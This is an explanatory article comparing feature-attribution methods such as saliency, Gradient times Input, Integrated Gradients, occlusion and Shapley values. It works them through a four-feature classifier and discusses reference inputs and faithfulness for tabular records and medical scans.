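# Comparing feature-attribution methods on tabular and medical-image classifiers

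## What a feature attribution is and what makes one faithful

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each input of a machine-learning model mattered to a single prediction. The inputs, or features, can be the entries of a patient's record, such as age or a blood value, or the pixels of a scan, in which case software usually lays the numbers over the image as a heatmap. Doctors and engineers use attributions to check what a model relies on. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing them, and the methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. Two attributions of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. The hard part of choosing between the methods is deciding what a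 correct attribution would look like.

### The classifier and its score

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Its input may be a short row of a table or a large image. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, modelled the risk of falls in 245,614 patients in south-east Scotland. They used 58 predictors: four demographic and three lifestyle factors, 27 other illnesses, a frailty category and 23 drugs that make falls more likely. Their model predicts the time to a first fall rather than a class, but attribution works the same way, and an attribution for one patient is a list of 58 numbers. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a neural network to tell three types of brain tumour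 apart on magnetic resonance images (MRI) of 384 by 384 pixels. A pixel-by-pixel attribution for one of these images has 147,456 entries, few of which mean anything on their own.

Such a network computes one number per class, called the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With only two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Either the logit or the probability can serve as the score, which is the model output that the attribution explains.

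Whether an attribution explains the logit or the probability can greatly change how important a feature appears. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital triage note with two redundant clinical flags. Deleting one flag lowers the two-class logit from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. A second loss of the same size would lower the probability to 0.75. The probability curve is nearly flat where the model is confident, so an attribution of the probability assigns the flag almost no importance.

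Using logits also has a weakness, because two networks with identical predictions can receive different attributions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's derivatives arbitrarily. The two-class logit avoids this problem because it is already a difference between the two classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that authors often don't make clear whether they use logits or probabilities, and gradient-based methods performed quite differently on the two in its own tests.

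The gradient is the list of the score's derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that feature moves slightly and the rest stay where they are. A neural network yields all of them in a single backward pass, whether there are 58 features or 147,456, which makes gradients cheap. Five standard methods turn gradients, or repeated runs of the model, into attributions:

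- Sensitivity analysis, also known as saliency or vanilla gradient, takes the size of the score's derivative with respect to each feature.
- Gradient times Input multiplies each derivative, sign included, by the feature's value.
- Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance the feature travelled.
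- Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, and records how far the score falls.
- Shapley sampling adds the features to a reference input in many random orders and averages the change in score as each one arrives.

Occlusion and Shapley sampling only need to run the model, so they also work on decision trees and other models without a usable gradient.

### The reference input

A feature's contribution to a score is measured against a reference input, which stands for "nothing present" and which many papers call the baseline. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input, occlusion and Shapley sampling usually take their replacement values from one, and Gradient times Input has an implicit reference of zero. Sensitivity analysis is the only method that doesn't use a reference.

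Sarpong and Commey use a two-feature model to show how much an attribution can depend on the reference input. The model's score is x1·x2, and the input is (1, 1). With a reference input of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 0.5 to each feature. With a reference input of (1, 0), it attributes 0 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2, because only feature 2 differs between the reference and the input. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions are correct.

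The same thing happens in real records, where it is easier to miss. Yan and colleagues used SHAP, a family of Shapley-based methods. Among their low-risk patients, age had an attribution near zero at about 65, negative below that and positive above. The average patient in the cohort was 67, and SHAP measures departure from the average prediction, so a typical age gets an attribution close to zero even though age surely matters to the risk of falling at 65.

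*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, recommends a reference input with a score near zero, so that the attributions describe the actual input and not the reference. An all-black image works well enough for handwritten digits. A patient record that contains no information is harder to imagine, and *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) uses the average patient in the training data as the reference in an experiment on prostate cancer.

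A black image is always available as a reference input for a scan, but Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* why black is not neutral in medicine. In pressure recordings of the esophagus, some diseases appear as low values because the normal pressure waves are absent. An all-zero reference therefore matches the recording in the diseased region. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between input and reference, so it gives that region almost no attribution. Blurred images and random noise are flawed references for a different reason, which is that they are unlike anything the model was trained on.

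Geiger and colleagues prefer to use a healthy version of the same recording, generated by a second model, as the reference input. It should have a neutral score, look like a real recording and stay close to the original. On three medical datasets it did better than the usual reference inputs. They also prove that with a perfect healthy version, the attribution is zero wherever that version matches the original, though this follows almost immediately from multiplying by the difference between the two. A drawback is that the attribution depends on what the second model produces as "healthy".

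### Reaction, contribution and importance in the world

People who ask whether a feature "matters" may want to know how much the score would change if the feature changed slightly, how much the feature contributed relative to a reference input, or whether it matters in the world outside the model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between the first two with an investment example. Suppose a model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B, and the person has put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B. The forecast is $115,000. An extra dollar would raise the forecast more if it went into B, whose derivative is 10 compared with 1.05 for A, but A contributed $105,000 of the forecast and B only $10,000. The two rankings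 are opposite, and both are correct because they measure different things.

Sensitivity analysis helps an investor decide where to put the next dollar. The other four methods try to measure each feature's contribution. A common mistake, which Sarpong and Commey report from published applied work, is to read an attribution as the change in the prediction if the feature rose by one unit. In the example, that reading would imply that investing one more dollar in A adds $105,000.

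A zero derivative at one input does not show that a model ignores a feature. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three conditions: the model's score never depends on the feature, the score does not depend on it anywhere near the actual input, and the score's derivative with respect to it is zero at that input. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. For example, the derivative for a blood value can be zero at a patient's current level, yet the prediction can still change if the value moves far enough.

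A feature's attribution can differ from its causal importance in the world. Suppose salt intake raised the risk of stroke only by raising blood pressure. A model that already has blood pressure would gain nothing from salt intake, so salt would get a low Shapley attribution, even though eating less of it would prevent strokes. *FADO* (2026), which estimates causal effects from tables, demonstrates this pattern on simulated data. A feature can also get a real attribution while having no connection with the disease. If a blood reading depends partly on the disease and partly on the machine that took it, a model can use the machine's identity to correct the reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and *Feature salience* (2026) notes that suppressors often improve a model's performance.

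Researchers at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, trained models on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models did better than chance by using unintended patterns in the data. A good attribution would identify those patterns, which would correctly explain the model's predictions but not why patients avoid beer or beans. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, these notions of relevance belong to different scientific questions and are not rival estimates of one quantity.

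### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate the distinction with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge weighs reasons that played no part in the prediction. They suggest this may be the worst case, which seems right because an implausible explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

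The same mistake is easy to make with heatmaps of scans, because a bright spot on a tumour is what a doctor hopes to see. Akter and colleagues found that a change in training made heatmaps overlap more with tumours without clearly making them more faithful. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with a penalty that pushes its heatmaps to stay consistent when the image is cropped or flipped. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for image networks that is not among the five. With the penalty, the brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of images instead of 27%, and the tumour's share of the whole heatmap rose from 11% to 18%. They also ran three tests of faithfulness, which remove or restore parts of the image in order of their heatmap values and track the class probability. One score improved, one got worse and one did not change. These changes were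 no larger than the spread between different splits of the patients, so they show no clear gain. The study used one dataset and one random seed, and it compared two networks, not two attribution methods.

Earlier researchers predicted the tumour type in these images from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy and the choice of slice. If a network uses those cues, a faithful heatmap will highlight areas outside the tumour, and a radiologist would mark that heatmap as wrong.

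Judging attributions by eye is no more reliable on simple images. Ancona and colleagues describe a handwritten zero for which Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle. The network may not have relied on that region, even though the attribution looks right to people because they know a zero has a hole.

It would be far better to compare each attribution with the correct one, but nobody has the correct attribution for real data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label from those that influence the model's prediction. An expert's outline of a tumour marks features that determine the label, but a faithful attribution must show what influenced the model, which may have learned a shortcut that no expert would think of. *How to Evaluate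 and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore calls the correct attribution on real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined".

Removing features and measuring how the score changes can help show which ones the model uses. Removing a pixel or a blood value, however, means replacing it with another value. The resulting input may resemble nothing in the training data, and the change in score then reflects both the loss of the feature and the model's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

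Even complete knowledge of a model may not determine a single correct attribution. The function x1·x2, for example, is fully known but has two correct attributions, one for each reference input. Researchers therefore use proxies and have to define their terms. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one of the more exact definitions. An attribution is faithful, for a given model and a given set of interventions on the input, if its numbers predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs of the altered kind. An attribution can therefore be faithful for one set of interventions and unfaithful for another, which is probably a fact about attributions rather than a defect in the definition.

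### A classifier with four features

A model small enough to work out by hand removes the doubt about what the model uses and leaves only the problem of dividing the credit. Take four features and the score

s(x) = min(x1 + x2, 1) + x3·x4²

where min picks the smaller of two numbers and s is the logit of a two-class classifier. The input is (1, 1, 2, 1) and the reference input is all zeros. At the input, the first term is min(2, 1) = 1 and the second is 2·1² = 2, so the score is 3. At the reference input it is 0. In probabilities, that is 0.95 against 0.5.

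Features 1 and 2 are redundant, like the two flags in the triage note. Their sum is capped at 1, and either one reaches the cap alone. Setting one of them to zero leaves the score at 3, but setting both to zero lowers it to 2. Features 3 and 4 interact because they enter the score as a product, so neither has any effect when the other is zero. Feature 4 is squared, so doubling it quadruples the product, while doubling feature 3 only doubles the product.

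Three points of score must be divided among the four features. The score is a sum of two terms with no feature in common, so one point belongs to features 1 and 2 together and two points belong to features 3 and 4 together. The formula does not determine how to split the points within each pair. Features 1 and 2 might get half a point each, or they might get nothing, since removing either one alone would not change the score. Feature 4 might get the same share as feature 3, or a larger one because of the square.

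## Three gradient methods worked out on a four-feature classifier

Sensitivity analysis, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients all work from derivatives of the score. For the four-feature classifier, the score is the logit s(x) = min(x1 + x2, 1) + x3·x4², and the input is (1, 1, 2, 1). There x1 + x2 equals 2, well above the cap of 1, so a slight change in feature 1 or feature 2 leaves the score where it is and both derivatives are 0. The derivative for feature 3 is x4² = 1, and the derivative for feature 4 is 2·x3·x4 = 4. With a reference input of all zeros, the three methods give these attributions:

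| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient times Input | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 3 |

The score rises by 3 between the reference input and the actual input, and only the Integrated Gradients row adds up to that.

### Sensitivity analysis

The idea of explaining one prediction by its gradient goes back to Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They took the derivative of the class probability with respect to each feature and kept the sign, so a positive entry means that raising the feature makes the class more likely. Their largest test used a table of 6,512 chemical compounds, with 142 counts of molecular substructures as features, and a model that predicts whether a compound causes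 mutations. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations had mostly positive derivatives, and all five that counteract them had mostly negative ones. The derivatives also showed an exception: epoxide groups raised the predicted risk in most compounds but not in steroids, which agrees with chemistry from the 1980s. These results are good evidence that the model had learned some chemistry, but weaker evidence for the method, because nobody checked the attributions against the model itself.

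Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the logit and dropped the sign, which gives the form now known as sensitivity analysis or saliency:

attribution of feature i = |∂s/∂xi|

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the map uses the largest. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The maps could locate objects even though the network was not trained on object positions. In a 2013 localisation contest, they had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on positions.

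To compute the attribution, a program runs the model once, selects the logit of one class, runs one backward pass and takes the absolute values of the derivatives. For the example, the result is (0, 0, 1, 4). Using the probability instead of the logit would multiply all four derivatives by 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045, and leave their order unchanged.

The method assumes a differentiable model whose gradients the user can compute. A hospital that can only send records to a vendor's model and receive its answers can't run a backward pass. Other models have no useful gradient. Baehrens and colleagues faced this problem with a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose output jumps from one class to another, so they fitted a smooth substitute to its decisions and differentiated that. Strictly speaking, the attributions describe the substitute, and even the best substitute disagreed with the original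 on 3% of cases in a table of 150 iris flowers with four measurements each.

The ranking also depends on the units, which is a problem for tables far more than for images. Suppose someone records feature 4 in a unit ten times smaller, so that its value is 10 instead of 1, and adjusts the model to match. The predictions stay the same, but the derivative falls from 4 to 0.4, and feature 3 ranks first. Pixels all share one unit, but the columns of a patient record have different units, so a derivative per year of age is hard to compare with a derivative per millimole of sodium. Dividing each column by its standard deviation, as Baehrens and colleagues did, makes the comparison fairer, though the ranking then depends on how much each feature varies in the training data.

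### Gradient times Input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, observed that saliency maps of photographs improve substantially if each derivative is multiplied by the pixel's value. The paper's main subject was DeepLIFT, a different attribution method, and the product served as a point of comparison. It has since become a standard method of its own:

attribution of feature i = xi · ∂s/∂xi

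This method is justified by a first-order Taylor approximation. The derivative is the slope of the score at the input, and multiplying it by the feature's value estimates how far the score would fall if the feature went to zero and the slope stayed constant. The calculation again takes one gradient evaluation, plus a multiplication.

If the score is linear, as in the two-investment forecast of Ancona and colleagues, the slope is constant and the estimate is exact. Sensitivity analysis returns the two derivatives. Gradient times Input returns the contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, which rank the investments in the opposite order from the derivatives. (The paper misprints the second contribution as $1,000.) Integrated Gradients from zero gives the same two amounts, because the average of a constant derivative is that constant.

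Gradient times Input gives a poor estimate on the four-feature classifier because the slope changes between the input and zero. Features 3 and 4 together contribute 2 points, but the method gives them 2 + 4 = 6. If all inputs shrink towards zero together, the product x3·x4² shrinks with the cube of the scale, so its slope is steepest at the input and flattens near zero. Applying the slope at the input over the whole distance predicts a fall three times too large.

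Gradient times Input has an implicit reference of zero, so a feature whose value is zero gets an attribution of zero regardless of the model. If a patient record codes "no earlier fall" as 0, the method cannot show that the absence of earlier falls lowers the risk.

Under this method, a feature's attribution stays the same when the feature is rescaled, because making its values ten times larger makes the derivative ten times smaller, but it changes when the zero point moves. For example, if a linear model adds w to the score per degree Celsius, a body temperature of 37 °C gets an attribution of 37w. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 98.6 and the derivative is w/1.8, so the attribution is about 55w, even though the model's predictions are the same.

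### Saturation

The more serious failure is that both single-gradient methods assign zero to features 1 and 2, which together contribute one of the three points. Their sum has passed the cap, so small changes to either feature don't affect the score, and the gradient for each is zero. This is called saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with nearly the same function, a small network whose output stops changing once two inputs add up to more than 1.

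The problem also occurs in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times Input missed the GATA pattern, while DeepLIFT found both. The label requires GATA, so the network very likely used it, although the label alone can't prove that.

Baehrens and colleagues had already considered the case where the gradient is zero. If the input is at a peak in the probability, the second derivatives still show the direction in which the probability falls fastest. They conceded that this doesn't help where the probability is completely flat, as it is along features 1 and 2, whose second derivatives are also zero.

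Using a single gradient also makes attributions jump near the edge of a flat region. If features 1 and 2 are lowered to 0.51 each, their sum of 1.02 is still over the cap, so Gradient times Input gives them 0. At 0.49 each, the sum is 0.98 and they get 0.49 apiece, although the score changes by only 0.02. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe the reverse jump in a unit that outputs nothing until its input passes 10. Just above that threshold, the output is barely more than zero, but Gradient times Input assigns the input slightly more than 10.

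### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed Integrated Gradients to look beyond the flat region, by averaging gradients along the line from the reference input x′ to the input x:

attribution of feature i = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input, and the integral is the average derivative along the path between them. Economists had used the same formula since the 1970s to divide the cost of a shared project among the people who benefit from it.

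In the example, the point at fraction α along the line is (α, α, 2α, α). The sum x1 + x2 is 2α, which reaches the cap at α = 0.5, so the derivative for features 1 and 2 is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average derivative is 0.5 and each feature changes by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. For feature 3, the derivative is α², which averages 1/3, and the feature changes by 2, so it gets 0.667. For feature 4, the derivative is 2·2α·α = 4α², which averages 4/3, and the feature changes by 1, so it gets 1.333.

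A real network has no formula that anyone can integrate by hand, so programs replace the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a reference input and a number of steps m.
2. Mark m equally spaced points on the line, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the score at every point.
4. For each feature, average the m derivatives and multiply by the distance from the reference input.
5. Compare the sum of the attributions with the difference in score, and increase m if they disagree.

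*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* finds that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though it uses 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Each step requires one gradient evaluation, so the method needs 20 to 300 times as many evaluations as either of the other two, but the count still doesn't grow with the number of features.

With 50 steps, the sum in the example gives 0.687 for feature 3 and 1.374 for feature 4, both about 3% too high. Each of the 50 points is the right end of its interval, and these derivatives grow along the line, so their values at the right end are higher than their averages over the interval. Moving each point to the middle of its interval gives 0.667 and 1.333 with the same amount of computation.

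The check in step 5 catches errors in the total but can miss errors that cancel, as features 1 and 2 show. One of the 50 points falls exactly on the kink at α = 0.5, where the derivative is undefined and the software has to use some value. If it uses 1, both features get the correct 0.5 and the total is 3.06. If it uses 0, both incorrectly get 0.48, but the total is 3.02, which looks better.

The choice between logit and probability matters more here than it did for a single gradient. Integrating the probability along the same line gives about (0.113, 0.113, 0.076, 0.151), which adds up to the rise from 0.5 to 0.95. Feature 3 now ranks below features 1 and 2 instead of above them, because it acts mostly near the end of the line, where the probability is already high and nearly flat, while they act early, when the probability is still changing quickly. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended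 explaining the value before the final sigmoid or softmax for a similar reason: redundant evidence dilutes every feature's share of a probability that can't exceed 1.

For features 3 and 4, Gradient times Input gave exactly three times the Integrated Gradients values. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove the general rule that if multiplying all inputs by any positive number t multiplies the score by t^k, then Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline equals Gradient times Input divided by k. The factor is three here because k is 3 for x3·x4².

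Many image networks consist of weighted sums, constant offsets (biases), and units that set negative values to zero. Without the biases, such a network has k = 1, so under this rule a single gradient gives the exact Integrated Gradients attribution. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases and found only a minor loss of accuracy in two applications. Their bias-free networks are also a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's statement that Gradient times Input adds up to the score only for linear models. Ordinary networks have biases, so the shortcut requires a model built without them.

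### Completeness and the other axioms

Integrated Gradients always adds up to the difference in score, a property known as completeness. The proof takes a few lines. Write g(α) for the score at fraction α of the line, so that g(0) is the score at the reference input and g(1) is the score at the actual input. As α grows, each feature moves at the constant speed xi − x′i. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂s/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

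Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the Integrated Gradients attributions. The two sides are equal, so the attributions sum to s(x) − s(x′).

In the example, g(α) = min(2α, 1) + 2α³. Its derivative is 2 + 6α² on the first half of the line and 6α² on the second, which integrates to 1 + 2 = 3. The kink between the two halves doesn't affect the result, because a single point adds nothing to an integral. A jump in the score would affect it, because the gradients don't capture the change at the jump. For example, a decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps, so all the gradients along the line are zero and Integrated Gradients would attribute nothing to any feature.

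Completeness is one of several axioms, or required properties, that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used to argue for their method. The others are:

- If the input and the reference input differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The paper's name for this is Sensitivity(a), which is unrelated to sensitivity analysis. It follows from completeness, and saturation makes both single-gradient methods violate it.
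- A feature that the score never depends on gets zero.
- Two networks that compute the same score for every input get the same attributions, however different their weights are.
- If a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Sensitivity analysis breaks this rule by discarding signs: the scores x and −x each give an attribution of 1, but their sum is always zero and gives 0.
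- Two features that are interchangeable in the model, and equal in both the input and the reference input, get equal attributions.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that changing a feature's units doesn't change its attribution, provided the reference input is converted along with the input and the model. The body temperature from earlier gets the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit if the reference is the same temperature in both, such as a healthy 36.6 °C.

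For features 1 and 2, the axioms alone determine the attributions. The weighted-sum axiom separates the two terms of the score, completeness assigns one point to the first term, and the two features are interchangeable, so each gets half. Features 3 and 4 aren't interchangeable, and their split depends on the path. If feature 3 rises from 0 to 2 first, the score doesn't change until feature 4 rises, so feature 4 gets both points. If feature 4 rises first, feature 3 gets both. Both paths satisfy completeness. The straight-line path raises the features together and gives 0.667 points to feature 3 and 1.333 to feature 4.

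Sundararajan, Taly and Yan prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally. This doesn't make Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies their axioms, because an average over several paths can satisfy them too, and Shapley values are such an average. The paper compares the two methods on min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with a reference input of zeros. Integrated Gradients credits feature 1 with the entire output of 1, because feature 1 is smaller all along the straight line, whereas the Shapley method gives each feature half. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives Integrated Gradients from other sets of axioms. This makes the method look less arbitrary, but a user still has to want those axioms, and none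 of them determines the reference input.

### Choosing the reference input

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The answer can change the ranking completely. Suppose the reference input for the four-feature classifier is the average patient in the training data, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). The average patient has a logit of 2, so only one point remains to divide, and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Feature 4, which ranked first against the reference of zeros, now gets zero because this patient has the average value for it. Features 1 and 2 get zero because the average patient has already reached the cap. These attributions correctly explain why this patient's score is above average, but they don't explain where all three points come from.

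Using an average patient as the reference can also violate the usual recommendation that the reference score be near zero. Here the reference has a logit of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, so the model already predicts the class with confidence. What the recommendation means also depends on the score used. A probability near zero means the model predicts that the class is absent, whereas a two-class logit of zero means a probability of 0.5, which favors neither class.

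Many recent medical studies use zeros. *MvBody* (2025), which predicts caesarean sections from body scans and medical data, uses black images and zero vectors to represent the absence of a signal. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) also uses a zero vector and explains the logit of the predicted class. What zero means in a table depends on how the researchers prepared the data. If they subtracted each column's mean, as is common, zero represents the average patient. If they kept the raw units, it may represent a patient with a blood pressure of zero. The same code can therefore compare patients with a different reference in each study, and readers need to know the scaling to tell which.

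A black image is a more natural way to represent the absence of input, but it also affects the attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied Integrated Gradients with a black reference to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The attributions concentrated on a few pixels around lesions, negative inside and positive along the border, and they concluded that the network responds to the lesions' edges. That may be right, but some retinal lesions, such as small haemorrhages, are dark, and a black reference shrinks their attributions as it does in the esophagus recordings. Using a second reference as well would help separate the network's behaviour from the effect of the black reference.

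Other researchers take the reference input from real data. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use a recording taken at rest. They point out that no living heart produces an all-zero recording and that cardiologists compare recordings with a resting one. The beats in the two recordings have to line up, or Integrated Gradients will attribute part of the score to the mismatch in timing. Their program therefore tries every shift within one heartbeat and keeps the one that matches best.

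For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) compares tumour slides with patches from tumour-free slides rather than with the dataset mean, because the mean leans towards the more common class.

Averaging over many reference inputs avoids reliance on any single one. The best-known version is Expected Gradients, which, as *FRInGe* (2026) summarises it, averages Integrated Gradients over references drawn from the training data. Geiger and colleagues compared this approach, using 50 random training images, with zeros and with their own generated healthy versions of each image. They measured how much of the attribution fell outside the region that experts had marked as diseased:

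| Reference input | Esophagus pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Average over 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version from a diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |

Averaging barely helped on the pressure recordings, made no difference on the X-rays and did worse than a plain black image on the brain scans. A random training image shows a different patient's anatomy, so a line between two patients' images passes through images that look like neither. The healthy versions did best, although most of the attribution still fell outside the marked region on all three datasets. The measure scores agreement with experts, so it reflects plausibility more than faithfulness.

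An earlier study tried similar healthy references on tabular medical records, but Geiger and colleagues note that it compared them with no alternatives.

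## Occlusion and Shapley sampling worked out on the same classifier

Occlusion and Shapley sampling use only the model's scores, not its derivatives. Occlusion removes a feature from an otherwise complete input, whereas Shapley sampling adds the feature to many incomplete inputs. The four-feature classifier's score is again the logit s(x) = min(x1 + x2, 1) + x3·x4², and the input is (1, 1, 2, 1). With zeros as replacement values, occlusion gives (0, 0, 2, 2) and the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1).

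### Occlusion

For a single feature i with the replacement value ri, the formula is

attribution of feature i = s(x) − s(x with ri in place of xi)

Removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone leaves the score at 3, because the two are redundant. Setting either feature 3 or feature 4 to zero makes their product zero and lowers the score by 2. The attributions add up to 4, although the score at the input is only 3 points above the score at the reference input. Occlusion counts the product twice, once for each of its factors, and omits the 1 point that is lost only when features 1 and 2 are removed together.

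Ancona and colleagues show that, with zero as the replacement value, a feature's occlusion attribution equals its value times the average derivative as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. Integrated Gradients also averages derivatives, but it moves all the features together. Occlusion gives feature 1 an attribution of zero because feature 2 stays at 1 and holds the sum at the cap, so the derivative is zero throughout.

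Occlusion on images usually removes a patch. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network recognised the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" because the dog's ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel affected the prediction most. The paper shows only three such photographs, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how often networks rely on the object.

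If the patches overlap, each pixel belongs to several of them. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, average over these patches:

D(P) = s(x) − s(x with replacement values in patch P)

attribution of pixel i = average of D(P) over all patches P that contain i

Their score is the logarithm of the odds, which for two classes is the logit in different units.

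Patch size affects the result because a larger patch can remove more redundant evidence at once. If the four features were a row of pixels, a patch two pixels wide would have three positions. Covering features 1 and 2 lowers the score by 1, covering features 2 and 3 lowers it by 2, and covering features 3 and 4 lowers it by 2. Averaging these drops over the patches that cover each feature gives attributions of (1, 1.5, 2, 2). The larger patch reveals the redundant pair, but feature 2 gets a higher attribution than feature 1 because it is next to feature 3, even though the model treats features 1 and 2 identically. In a table, the choice of patches is arbitrary because the column order is arbitrary.

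The same trade-off appears in photographs. Ancona and colleagues found that the heatmap focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but they found the resulting maps hard to read. They preferred patches of 10 by 10 pixels, since much larger ones blurred the map.

Occlusion runs the model once on the original input and once for each feature or patch, so the 58 predictors in the falls study require 59 runs. On a brain scan of 384 by 384 pixels, a 10-by-10 patch moved one pixel at a time has 140,625 positions, while a 16-by-16 patch moved by its own width has 576. Zintgraf and colleagues tried ten replacements at every position and needed 20 to 70 minutes per photograph, depending on the network.

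### Shapley values

Features 1 and 2 illustrate a standard objection to removing one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, make the same objection with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value doesn't change the answer, so a method that hides one at a time scores both as irrelevant. They instead measure what a feature adds to every possible set of the other features, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players.

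Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have their actual values and all the others are absent. For now, absent features are zero, so v is 2 for the set of features 3 and 4, and 0 for feature 3 alone. With d features in total, the Shapley value is

attribution of feature i = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is what feature i adds to S. The factor in front is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds on arrival.

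Feature 3 adds 2 points if feature 4 is already there and nothing otherwise. Four sets contain feature 4 but not feature 3, and their probabilities are 2/24, 2/24, 2/24 and 6/24. They add up to one half, so feature 3 gets 1 point.

Shapley proved that this formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. They resemble those for Integrated Gradients, but they refer to sets of features:

- Efficiency: another name for completeness.
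- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: the attributions for the sum of two scores are the sums of the attributions for each.

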